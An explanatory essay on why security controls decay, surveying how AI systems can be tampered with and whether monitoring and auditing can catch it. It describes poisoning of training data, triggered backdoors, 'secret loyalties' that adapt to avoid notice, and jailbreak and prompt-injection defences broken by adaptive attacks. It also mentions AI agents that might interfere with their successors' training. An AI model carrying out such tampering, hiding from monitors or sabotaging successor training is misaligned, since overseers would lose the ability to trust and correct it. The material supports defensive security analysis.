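# Why security controls fail over time, and whether monitoring, anomaly detection and auditing can expose tampering in AI systems

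## What is a security control, and what does it mean to tamper with an AI system?

A security control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a breach of security. Locks, passwords, alarms, backup copies, staff rules and audits are all security controls. The glossary entry *security control* from NIST, the US standards agency for technology, applies the term to information systems, where a control is a safeguard for the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of information. ISO/IEC 27002 (2022), a joint standard from two international standards bodies, defines a control more loosely as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. Its definition includes a note that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume.

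Computer security controls have a long history of failure. Attackers broke some and bypassed others, and owners neglected many. People who worry about AI systems often cite this history to argue that prevention will not be enough, and that these systems also need monitoring, anomaly detection (software that flags unusual events) and logs of what happened. Whether they are right depends partly on what these measures would have to detect.

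Security controls differ in when they act. A bank card's PIN is a preventive control because it keeps a thief from using the card at all. A text message about a purchase in a country the owner has never visited is a detective control. Cancelling the card and refunding the money are corrective controls. GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026), part of the manual that the US Government Accountability Office publishes for auditors of federal computer systems, defines risk in terms of what "will not be prevented, or detected and corrected, on a timely basis". Detection is paired with correction in this definition, while prevention can work by itself. If nobody acts on the text message, the thief keeps spending.

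Data or a system has integrity if nobody has changed it without authority. Security specialists list integrity alongside confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what is secret) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Integrity can matter even when confidentiality does not. In ISO/IEC's example, a company's published accounts are no longer secret, but their integrity remains critical. Similarly, if a developer gives away an AI model for anyone to download, nobody needs to steal it, but someone can still distribute an altered copy.

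In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity has been neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Providers already have a reason to protect availability, because an outage immediately costs them revenue, and the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting models from theft. No equivalent existed for integrity when they wrote. Banerjee and Aarne are asking for government programmes, so they have a reason to call the field neglected, but their point about incentives is fair, because customers who would notice an outage may never notice that a model has been altered.

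### Where someone could tamper

Tampering with an AI system means changing any part of it without authorisation, in a way that alters or is meant to alter its behaviour. Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an assistant that runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and repeatedly computes how likely each possible next word or word piece is.

The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, much of it collected from the public web. Data poisoning means placing material in that text so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. An outsider can do this without breaking into anything, because the developer's own software collects the material. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. They say the text was then used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and that users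 could afterwards get past the model's safety guardrails. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a few documents could poison a model of any size, which is an extrapolation, since the largest commercial models are far bigger.

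Poisoning the public web is also unreliable, because an outsider cannot control whether the text gets through the developer's filters. A later, smaller round of training turns the raw model into an assistant. Most of the data for this round is private, so the likely attacker is an insider, who can study the filters and write material to get past them. But where a developer trains on thumbs-up ratings from users, people with no inside access can influence the model by rewarding bad answers.

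Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. An insider, or an intruder with an insider's password, could alter them directly. Banerjee and Aarne rank this threat low because crude edits can be detected. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's prediction error jump above the values that developers log with each saved copy. An attacker who wants the model to keep working could instead train an altered version elsewhere and replace the genuine one with it. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about this kind of swap.

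The finished weights are stored in files, often in a registry that servers download them from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever gains control of the registry can replace the model for every application that relies on it. The hospital probably did not train its own model, so a supplier could also tamper with the file before delivering it. Or the supplier could provide a doctored adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a larger model's behaviour without altering that model's file.

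Serving software loads the weights into memory and runs them. An intruder with full control of that machine can alter the running copy, such as the settings that make some words more likely than others, while the file on disk remains unchanged. The hospital's administrators and the cloud company that rents out the machine may have the same access. Zhang and colleagues also describe operators who retrain a model automatically and deploy the new weights without anyone reviewing what changed. An attacker who can alter the retraining data can tamper with such a model without access to the server.

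The software places the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, before every user's text. It is plain text and probably the easiest part of the system to change. One employee with permission to edit it can alter the assistant's behaviour for every doctor at once. In May 2025, xAI blamed such an edit for strange answers from its chatbot Grok.

Many assistants also draw on stored documents, a memory of earlier sessions, and tools such as search or email. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who puts a false medical record into an assistant's long-term memory. When a clinician later asks about a dose, the model reasons validly from that record to a dangerous answer, even though its weights are unchanged. The supplier of a connected tool could do something similar by changing what the tool returns. A hostile message counts as tampering if it leaves something in the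 memory or document store that shapes later answers, but not if it only misleads the model for a single conversation, because then it changes no part of the system.

Finally, other software passes the model's output to the doctor, often through filters that block unsafe text. An insider or a filter's supplier could switch the filter off or make it delete a warning, and an engineer who inspected only the model would find nothing wrong.

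Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are the most likely attackers and that insiders are moderately likely ones, though they do not base this on a count of incidents. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They also include AI agents that might interfere with the training of their successors. When they wrote, they thought models probably could not do this yet but might soon be able to.

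### Why "manipulated logic" is hard to point to

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule down. If payments above $10,000 need a manager's approval, that number appears in the code or its settings. If a dishonest employee changes it to $100,000, a reviewer who compares the old and new versions can find the change and understand it.

A language model has no single line of code for a behaviour such as warning a doctor about an overdose. Training adjusts billions of weights a little at a time, and the behaviour comes from a great many of them acting together, many of which also contribute to other behaviours. A reviewer who compares two versions of the model file will see that a vast number of weights differ, but not which differences matter or what they do. A legitimate update could produce a similar list of differences.

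Training data can be read, but reading it may not reveal tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers told a second language model exactly how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it produced, and the second model still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In work on inductive backdoors, neither the bad behaviour nor its trigger (the input or circumstance that activates it) has to appear in the training data, because the model arrives at both by generalising from other material.

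Tampering can be hard to detect from a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues observe that conventional programs tend to fail with explicit symptoms that engineers know how to diagnose, whereas attacks on language models often cause failures that depend on context and fit no standard measure. An untouched model can also answer the same question differently on different days, so one odd answer is weak evidence of tampering.

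Tampering can be hard to find in ordinary software too, because programs can run to millions of lines and a planted flaw can pass for an honest mistake. Much of an AI system is itself ordinary software or plain text, and a reviewer can easily read an altered system prompt. The difficulty specific to AI lies in changes to the weights, where researchers are still working out how to find a backdoor.

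### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse (for example, less capable or more expensive to run), and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. They expect sabotage to be fairly easy to catch because performance tests would show the drop.

Subversion ranges from mild to severe, with general bias, such as a steady lean towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, at the mild end. Evaluators can find this lean by asking many politically sensitive questions, because it shows throughout the model's answers, although they may well disagree about what a neutral answer would be. This works for a bias that somebody thought to test for. Banerjee and Aarne mention in a footnote that an attacker could buy certain shares and then tilt a model in favour of them, which a set of political questions would miss.

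Triggered backdoors are further along the spectrum. A coding model might write insecure code only when its surroundings look like a US government project, or a military drone might work normally until its camera picks up a particular marking. Evaluators who never happen on the trigger see a normal model. The secret loyalty is at the far end. A model with a secret loyalty works towards the attacker's interests in all sorts of situations, needs no trigger, and adapts its behaviour to avoid notice. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models of the time lacked the ability to do this. They add that the same poisoning technique might produce either a simple backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. If so, a method that produces a crude trigger in one generation of models could produce a secret loyalty in a later one.

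The line between sabotage and subversion is blurry. A drone that has been tampered with so that it won't engage marked targets performs badly, but only in one circumstance. Banerjee and Aarne reasonably classify this as subversion, but their optimism about catching sabotage then applies only to damage that shows up in general testing. Their report opens with an invented example, set in 2028, of damage that such testing misses. A poisoned coding agent adds flaws only to American software, at a rate within the normal range for machine-written code, and nine months pass before its developer finds out.

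### Changes that only look like tampering

Many innocent events also change what an AI system does. Providers routinely replace models and rewrite system prompts, and an authorised update can alter answers far more than a careful attacker would risk. Engineers load the wrong file or mistype a setting. Zhang and colleagues list gradual shifts in what users submit and refreshes of the document index among the sources of what engineers call model drift. When a new drug comes on the market, doctors ask different questions and get different answers, even if no file in the system has changed.

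Tampering differs from an update in that nobody with authority approved it. An AI system's answers don't show whether a change was approved, though a record of who approved which change might. Telling tampering from an accident can be harder still, since a wrong setting looks the same whether or not someone intended it. Approval is also a less clear test at the top of a company, because an executive who orders staff to train a hidden loyalty into a product has, on paper, approved the change. Banerjee and Aarne allow for this by defining integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized" modifications, so a change that its author hides from everyone else still violates integrity.

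Engineers judge a detector by its detection rate, which is the share of attacks or malicious changes that it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that it flags. They need both, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. If ten of 1,010 changes to a system are malicious, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags nine of the malicious changes and 50 of the harmless ones. Most of its 59 alarms are false because the base rate of attacks is low, at about 1% of events.

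### Monitoring and auditing

Monitoring means watching a system continuously while it runs. Auditing mostly means reviewing its past behavior, though auditors can also examine a model before its release. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) shows how the same kind of rule can serve both. The rules apply to the sequence of a system's inputs and outputs, and checking the sequence so far can show that a rule is satisfied, violated or not yet settled. One rule for a customer-service assistant is that it must not ship a product before payment is confirmed. A monitor can detect a violation as soon as the shipping order goes out, and with a prediction step added it may be able to block the order first. Another rule is that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. The day after the invoice arrives, this rule is still unsettled, and an auditor with a year's log is better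 placed to list the unpaid invoices.

Both uses need only black-box access, the ability to query a system or observe its inputs and outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect the weights and code as well. A rule about inputs and outputs catches only tampering that breaks it, so someone has to have thought of the rule beforehand.

Auditing also has an older sense, which is examining the controls themselves. GAO asks federal auditors to judge a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness separately. Suppose the hospital requires two people to approve any change to the system prompt. The auditor asks whether two approvals could stop a dishonest employee (design), whether the hospital has put the requirement into force (implementation), and whether every change during the audit period was approved as required, and by whom (operating effectiveness). A hospital can do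 well on the first two and still fail on the third because an administrator made one edit without the required approvals. To find that edit, the auditor needs an audit trail, a stored record of events that can be used to reconstruct past actions.

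## Why have security controls failed in the past?

Many security controls were sound in design but failed because people didn't follow them, as when an administrator edits a system prompt without the required approvals. Others failed even though their owners followed the instructions, because a mathematician found a faster attack or an intruder used a route the designers hadn't considered. Six causes account for most of the well-known failures, and many cases involve more than one.

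### Analysis and computing improve

A hash function computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a file of any length. If the file changes, the hash should change too. Companies rely on this when they digitally sign software or documents, because they sign the hash, not the file. Anyone who can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same hash (a collision) can therefore get the harmless file signed and attach the signature to the harmful one.

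Every hash function has collisions, which are different files with the same hash, because there are more possible files than possible hashes. Security depends on how hard collisions are to find. For a hash of n bits, an attacker who tries files at random needs roughly 2^(n/2) attempts, which is 2^64 for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1, the two functions that the software industry used for decades. Stevens's *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks* explains that nobody has proved an attacker must do this much work. A hash function is called collision resistant only because nobody knows a faster method. A newly published attack can therefore weaken every system that uses the function, even if those systems haven't changed.

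Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, published MD5 in 1992. By 1994 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers had found a practical collision attack on its main component, the step that MD5 repeats for each block of a file. Stevens thinks this should have been an important warning, but software makers kept adopting MD5 for another ten years. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced a collision for the whole function in about 2^40 steps. By 2009 a collision took only 2^16, or about 65,000, steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second.

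Many people still saw little danger in these early collisions, because the two files differed only in a short stretch of random-looking data. In 2007, Stevens and two colleagues showed how to make collisions between files with different, meaningful beginnings. A team used this method against a commercial certificate authority, a company whose signature web browsers accept as proof of a website's identity. Each attempt took about a day on 215 PlayStation 3 consoles, and the team succeeded on the fourth weekend. The certificate they obtained would have let its holder impersonate any secure website, so the researchers backdated it to make it useless to thieves.

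Certificate authorities quickly dropped MD5. Microsoft tightened its rules for them in 2009, and an industry forum banned MD5 signatures in 2011. In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that had infected selected computers in the Middle East, possibly since 2007. Flame spread partly by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. A Microsoft licensing service was still automatically issuing certificates signed with MD5, and Flame's makers used a collision to turn one into a certificate for signing software. Stevens analysed the collision and found that it used an unpublished method, so Flame's makers evidently had first-rate cryptographers. On Windows XP they would not have needed a collision, because any of the licensing certificates could sign an update there.

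SHA-1 went out of use in a more orderly way. It became a US federal standard in 1995, according to NIST, and Wang's team published the first attack on the full function in 2005, though the attack took too much computation for anyone to carry out. NIST deprecated SHA-1 for new digital signatures in 2011, but many companies kept using it. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reported a practical collision and said a main reason companies had kept using SHA-1 was that nobody had seemed able to find one. Google (2017), which supplied the computers, put the work at nine quintillion SHA-1 computations. The first phase alone took 6,500 years of processor time across many machines, but the whole attack was still more than 100,000 times faster than trying files at random.

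A year earlier, Grooten (2016) had predicted in *How broken is SHA-1 really?* that browsers would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates long before anyone could forge one. For websites, he was more or less right. SecurityWeek reports that certificate authorities stopped issuing them on 1 January 2017, seven weeks before Google's announcement. The first collision of the more dangerous kind, in which the attacker freely chooses how each input begins, came in 2020. But Grooten also mentions that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had to reverse part of its withdrawal because some security devices were generating SHA-1 certificates.

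| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1992 | 1995 |
| First serious weakness | By 1994, in its main component | 2005 |
| First collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| Withdrawal | Industry ban for web certificates in 2011 | Deprecated for new signatures in 2011; no new web certificates from 2017; NIST to end remaining protective uses by the end of 2030 |
| Known use by attackers | Flame, discovered in 2012 | None on record comparable to Flame |

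There were years of warning about both functions. MD5 collisions had been public for eight years when Flame was discovered, and by then the decisive weakness was one service that Microsoft had overlooked. But intelligence agencies might have found collisions earlier, and outsiders can't tell how much earlier. Flame used an unpublished collision method, which suggests that public research lags behind secret research.

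### Attackers find another route

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted a computer at the Pentagon that people with different security clearances could share. Its candidate was Multics, an operating system that MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs had designed with security as a main goal from the start. Honeywell had taken over Multics in 1970, when it bought General Electric's computer business. The Air Force proposed a project to make Multics more secure, but Honeywell declined, saying it was secure enough. So two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to collect evidence that it wasn't.

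Karger and Schell published their security evaluation of Multics in 1974 and reprinted it in 2002 with a retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*. They had less than half of one person's time for the evaluation, so they aimed to find one weakness in each of the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They found several. The work took about 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time, and they judged that a recent computer science graduate with nine months of Multics experience could have done it.

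Multics stored passwords only in scrambled form and recorded every login, but the evaluators could impersonate any user, including the system administrator, without guessing a password or deceiving the login program. They logged in as ordinary users, exploited a flaw elsewhere to reach protected memory, and changed the record of who they were. They also copied the password file, but only for completeness, because they could already read every file and had little use for passwords.

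One of the flaws arose after the designers dropped an early rule guaranteeing that a certain processor register always pointed to a safe area of memory. The rule had got in the way of some programming languages. The designers began to search the core of the system for code that still relied on the guarantee, but they never finished. Karger and Schell guessed correctly that the search had missed something. The decision to drop the rule was reasonable, and so was the older code when its programmers wrote it, but together they created a security hole.

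The Multics case is still one of the better arguments against relying only on finding and patching such holes. MIT had independently closed one of them in February 1973 by rejecting the kind of input that caused it, but had not solved the general problem of checking what users pass to privileged programs. Honeywell then brought out a new machine, the 6180, whose hardware happened to remove every hole in the report. A cursory look at the 6180's software turned up new ones, and one of these took less than five hours to find, confirm and exploit. In September 1973 the evaluators used it to put an unauthorised message on the operator's console at Honeywell's own plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not work out the cause until March 1974.

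Testing can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, because testers may miss a hole and an attacker needs only one. Karger and Schell therefore argued for rebuilding Multics around a security kernel, a small core that checks every access to data and is simple enough for people to prove correct. The Air Force cancelled the work in 1976, so nobody found out whether it would have succeeded for Multics. In 2002 Karger and Schell wrote that commercial systems had few, if any, fundamentally new kinds of weakness and mostly lacked even the protections of the original Multics. Schell had helped to design one of the kernels they recommended, so they were not neutral, but their account of how the holes arose does not depend on whether the remedy is right.

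The evaluators also tested whether anyone would notice tampering. They planted a trap door (a hidden way in that opens only for someone who supplies a secret key) in the Multics software at MIT. The staff there regularly checked the modification dates of system files, so the evaluators set the dates back. They rehearsed their break-ins on a similar machine at another site so that a crash would not alert MIT. Later they put a harmless version of a trap door into the 6180 software, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Although the 1974 report contained a hint about it, nobody found it until about a year after publication, when people doing an intensive security audit at General Motors came across an odd error message.

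### The control trusts something the attacker has changed

Honeywell's contract required it to give the Pentagon the system's source code, the human-readable text of its programs, so that the Pentagon could inspect the code and rebuild the system from it. Rebuilding requires a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions that a machine runs. The 1974 report pointed out that a doctored compiler could put a trap door into the rebuilt system even if the source code was clean.

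Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, read this and tried it. He explained the idea in three stages in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984).

He started with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can include any amount of extra material, which they also copy.

The next stage relies on the Unix compiler's ability to compile itself. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to handle a new symbol, such as the code for a vertical tab. The programmer first has to write the symbol's numerical value, 11, into the compiler's source code and compile it. The resulting compiler contains the value, so the programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. Every later version will still translate the symbol correctly, even though the number no longer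 appears in the source, because each compiled version passes the value to the next.

Thompson then combined the two. He altered the compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this at once, so he added a second alteration, which recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both alterations into the new copy. He compiled this version once, installed it, and restored the original source code. From then on, the source code of both programs was clean, but anyone who compiled them got compromised versions.

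Reviewing source code is a sensible control, but it assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking would protect someone who used untrusted code. He slightly overstated the problem, because programmers have since developed diverse double-compiling, which can expose tampering in a compiler by comparing the outputs of independent compilers.

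The attack was also easier than it sounds. The programmer Russ Cox got the original code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated machine of the period, as he describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code was 99 lines plus a 20-line script, and Cox dated it to 1974 or 1975. Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs to pick up the doctored compiler. They noticed something was wrong because a bug made the compiler slightly bigger each time it compiled itself, and without that bug they might have kept it. They eventually ended up with a clean copy, but by Thompson's account they never found out what had been wrong with the old one.

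Stuxnet, a program that security companies discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It hid its interference by altering the software that operators and engineers relied on to monitor and inspect the plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes a version that recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the valves, so the operators' screens showed a healthy plant. The security company Symantec found that Stuxnet had also replaced the software that engineers used to read the program in a controller, so an engineer who checked the code would not have seen Stuxnet's additions.

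### People study a fixed defence and adapt to it

For many years, the standard protection on a personal computer was antivirus software that looked for signatures, which are byte patterns taken from known malicious programs (unrelated to digital signatures). The vendor collects a new virus, extracts a pattern that identifies it, and sends the pattern to every customer. This works well against a virus that does not change.

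Virus writers, however, can buy the same antivirus software as everyone else and test their programs on it before release. They can also change a program's bytes without changing what it does. According to Schulze and Silomon's history of security controls, *Revisiting Past Cyber Security Recommendations*, vendors responded in the 2000s by adding methods that look at how a program behaves. In 2014 Brian Dye, a senior executive at Symantec, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus software caught only about 45% of attacks. Symantec had a commercial reason to give a low figure, because it was about to sell services for detecting intruders who had already got in, but companies rarely volunteer that their best-known product misses more than half of attacks.

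Defences for machine-learning models have a worse record, and researchers have documented it better. Most of this work concerns adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them, such as a picture of a cat that the model labels as a lorry. Since the mid-2010s researchers have published a great many defences, usually with tests in which the defence did well. Others then designed new attacks for each particular defence:

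- In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten.
- In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single leading conference. They defeated six completely and one partly.
- In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen newer defences and circumvented all of them.
- In 2025 a group including Carlini and Tramèr turned to language models, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and against hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

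The defences failed for much the same reason each time. Their inventors had tested them only against attacks that already existed, or had made only a modest effort to design new ones. Tramèr and colleagues noted that many of the thirteen papers did include tests with adaptive attacks, but that these attacks were too weak. People find it hard to try wholeheartedly to break their own inventions, and these inventors had less incentive to try because they wanted to publish.

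These numbers have limitations. The testers chose which defences to attack, except in 2018, when they took all the papers from one conference that met their criteria. They usually assumed an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, which real attackers may not. The defences were also meant to protect models from deceptive inputs, so their record is evidence about detecting tampering only by analogy. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered inputs, did hold up in the 2018 test about as well as its inventors had claimed, though they had claimed only partial protection.

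### Controls decay when nobody looks after them

In 2017, intruders stole the personal data of about 148 million people from Equifax, one of the three large American companies that keep records of people's debts and payments. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, widely used web software, on a site where consumers dispute errors in their records.

Intruders breached Equifax in 2017 through a publicly known software flaw, although a fix had been available since March. Equifax's security staff had sent administrators a notice to install it. GAO's 2018 report on the breach found that the mailing list was out of date, so the notice never reached the people responsible for the affected site. A scan a week later also missed the flaw. The intrusion began in mid-May and lasted 76 days.

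Equifax had a device that inspected traffic in and out of its network for signs of an attack. Most of the traffic was encrypted, and the device needed a valid digital certificate to decrypt it. The certificate had expired and nobody had renewed it. The device was configured to let encrypted traffic through uninspected when this happened, so nothing seemed to be broken. When staff installed a new certificate on 29 July 2017, they noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately.

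Official accounts differ on how long the device had been blind. A December 2018 report by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee gave 19 months, while GAO wrote that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. Part of the gap arises because the House figure runs to the discovery in July and GAO's only to the start of the breach in May. The accounts also differ on when the certificate expired, with the House figure putting it around the beginning of 2016 and GAO's around the middle of that year. On either account, the device was blind for months before the breach began and throughout it.

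The House report also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, 79 of them on equipment for monitoring its most important sites. So many lapses suggest that nobody was responsible for keeping track of certificates. A broken monitor produces no alarms, and neither does a working monitor on a quiet network, so staff cannot tell which they have unless somebody regularly sends a harmless test attack past it. The case also shows the value of monitoring, because the device exposed the intruders as soon as it could read the traffic again.

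### Those who could fix the control do not bear the loss

In 1993 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a study of fraud at cash machines. Banks had invested in strong encryption to protect customers' PINs, but Anderson found that hardly any thieves had broken it. The thieves exploited mistakes in how banks had installed and managed the systems, or they worked for the bank.

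Some cash machines, for example, printed the customer's full account number on the receipt. Thieves stood in the queue, watched people type their PINs, picked up their discarded receipts, and made copies of the cards. A New York bank lost more than $80,000 this way. A British bank went on printing the full number for years afterwards, and stopped only after Anderson demonstrated the fraud on television.

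It would have cost banks little to stop printing the numbers. Anderson argued that they delayed because the wrong people were paying for the fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks told customers that the system could not be at fault, and customers had almost no way to prove otherwise. In a later essay, *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson wrote that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands became careless as a result and suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money better, because they were trying to reduce their own losses.

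The mechanism is plausible, although a comparison of a few countries can't rule out other differences between their banks. It also applies to Equifax, where most of the people whose data the intruders took had never chosen to be customers and could not take their business elsewhere. Anderson also blamed secrecy. When an aircraft crashes, investigators publish what went wrong and other airlines learn from it. Banks kept their frauds quiet, so designers kept guarding against attacks they had imagined and overlooked the ones that were happening. Karger and Schell had made a similar complaint in 1974 about managers whose computer systems had been broken into by testers.

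### Technical and organisational causes

Four of the six causes are mainly technical. Advances in mathematics and computing would have weakened MD5 however well it was managed, and even careful owners face unexpected routes of attack, altered tools and opponents who adapt. The other two causes, decay and misplaced losses, are organisational. Equifax could have renewed its certificate, and the British bank could have printed fewer digits, without any new technology.

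Organisations' decisions still strongly affected how much harm the technical failures did. Cryptographers broke MD5, but Microsoft left it in a service that could sign Windows updates. The Multics designers knew that dropping their old rule was risky but did not finish the search that would have made it safe.

Schulze and Silomon go further and say that failures of basic, decades-old controls are behind most breaches, and that organisations today have the knowledge they need but struggle to manage complexity. Their main evidence is a 2023 list by two US security agencies of the most common configuration mistakes in large networks, with unchanged default settings at the top. The list does not count the breaches these mistakes led to, so it cannot support the claim that they are behind most breaches. Attackers who can get in with a default password also have little reason to reveal a technique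 like the one in Flame, so a count of known breaches will make the organisational causes look larger, relative to the technical ones, than they are.

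## Is failure inevitable, and does it justify relying on detection?

A control can be useful even if attackers will eventually defeat it. Suppose a control has a 1% chance of failing in any given year. It will almost certainly fail within several centuries, but it has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years, and its owner may not need it for longer than that. People often conclude from this history that attackers eventually defeat every control, and nobody can refute that, because a control that has held for thirty years might still fail tomorrow. But that conclusion matters less to owners than how often controls fail while somebody still depends on them, which can't be estimated from a list of famous failures.

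### The selection problem

MD5, Multics and Equifax are well known because something went wrong. Hardly anyone writes case studies about controls that held, so a reader who judges controls by the published cases will overestimate how often they fail.

Lists of software flaws have a milder version of this problem. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006) analyses the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could use to breach a system's security. It cautions that its data come from an "uncontrolled population" of people who report flaws for many different reasons. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) discussed Sendmail, a mail program notorious for its security holes, and argued that a long history of bugs does not show that a product is less secure than its rivals today. He preferred to ask how thoroughly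 the product had been audited, who had audited it, and how complex its latest holes were. By then, the new holes found in Sendmail were complex and hard to see, which suggests that people had already found the easy ones.

Selection bias can also make failure look less common than it is, because the most successful attacks stay secret, as Flame's collision method did until 2012. A fairer test would choose a group of controls without regard to whether they had failed, and see what happened to all of them.

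### Hash functions failed at one job and held at another

Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* comes close to such a test. Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, who worked on the cryptocurrency Zcash, compiled it in February 2017. It lists the best published attacks on 21 widely studied hash functions and distinguishes two kinds of attack.

In a collision attack, the kind that broke MD5 and SHA-1, the attacker creates two files with the same hash. A second-preimage attack is much harder because the attacker has to match the hash of a file someone else chose. An attacker who makes a thousand files has almost 500,000 pairs that might collide, but only a thousand chances to match a fixed target. For an n-bit hash, finding a second preimage by trying files at random takes about 2^n attempts, compared with 2^(n/2) for a collision. MD5 hashes have 128 bits, so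 a second preimage takes about 2^64 (18 quintillion) times as many attempts.

By 2017, nine of the 21 hash functions were unsafe against collision attacks, and two more were doubtful. A second-preimage attack had broken only one of the 21, Snefru. It dates from 1990, when academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a function by studying how differences between inputs spread through it.

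Wilcox-O'Hearn's criteria slightly favoured the hash functions. The best preimage attack he lists against MD5 takes about 2^123 steps instead of 2^128, but he did not count it as an improvement because it needs a vast amount of memory. He also left out attacks with unrealistic requirements, such as a message 2^56 blocks long. Counting these attacks would add theoretical weaknesses, but no practical attacks.

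Someone who wants to replace a file that an honest developer has already published needs a second preimage, and Wilcox-O'Hearn found no practical way to get one even for MD5. A supplier who prepares the original file can use a collision instead. Engineers sometimes misjudge which attack threatens them. Engineers at VeriSign, an American certificate authority, believed collisions did not endanger their MD5 certificates until the team with the PlayStations obtained a false certificate.

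None of the listed functions from 2000 or later had been broken, even by a collision attack. Perhaps designers had learned how to build secure ones, but Wilcox-O'Hearn admitted that this might also be a 17-year pause before the next discovery.

### Does software get safer with age?

A former Multics developer writes on Multicians, a website about the system, that nobody ever discovered a back door in any Multics running on Honeywell's 6180 machine. Auditors did eventually find Karger and Schell's own trap door, so the developer may have meant that nobody found a hostile one. Even so, this is weak evidence that the controls held. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* reports that MIT researchers who audited the core of Multics in 1973 found at least eight exploitable vulnerabilities, though these were easy to repair. The Pentagon machines that handled classified data admitted only people with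 security clearances, so few hostile people had the chance to attack them.

Better evidence comes from OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security their priority. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed the version of May 1998 for seven and a half years. It traced each of 140 reported vulnerabilities back to the version that introduced it, and found that 87 were already in the 1998 version. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that, by the end, people had found about two-thirds of all the vulnerabilities in the 1998 version. But half of the ones they found had taken at least 2.6 years to find.

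In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla had earlier concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that finding and patching flaws hardly improved software. But the database he used did not reliably show when a flaw first appeared, whereas Ozment and Schechter worked this out from the source code. They acknowledge that the number of reports depends on how hard people look, which nobody records, so some of the decline could be due to searchers moving on to other software.

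Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser. In both, known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time, but newly written code was not reliably safer than older code had been when it was new. The latest versions probably look more secure than they are, because people haven't had time to find their flaws. Old code seems to improve as people repair it, but most owners never have a finished product, because developers keep adding new code.

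### How long vulnerabilities last

Those studies count reported vulnerabilities. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) instead examined a private collection of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. All of them used zero-day vulnerabilities, for which no fix was publicly available. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the collection contained 207 exploits that one research group had developed between 2002 and 2016.

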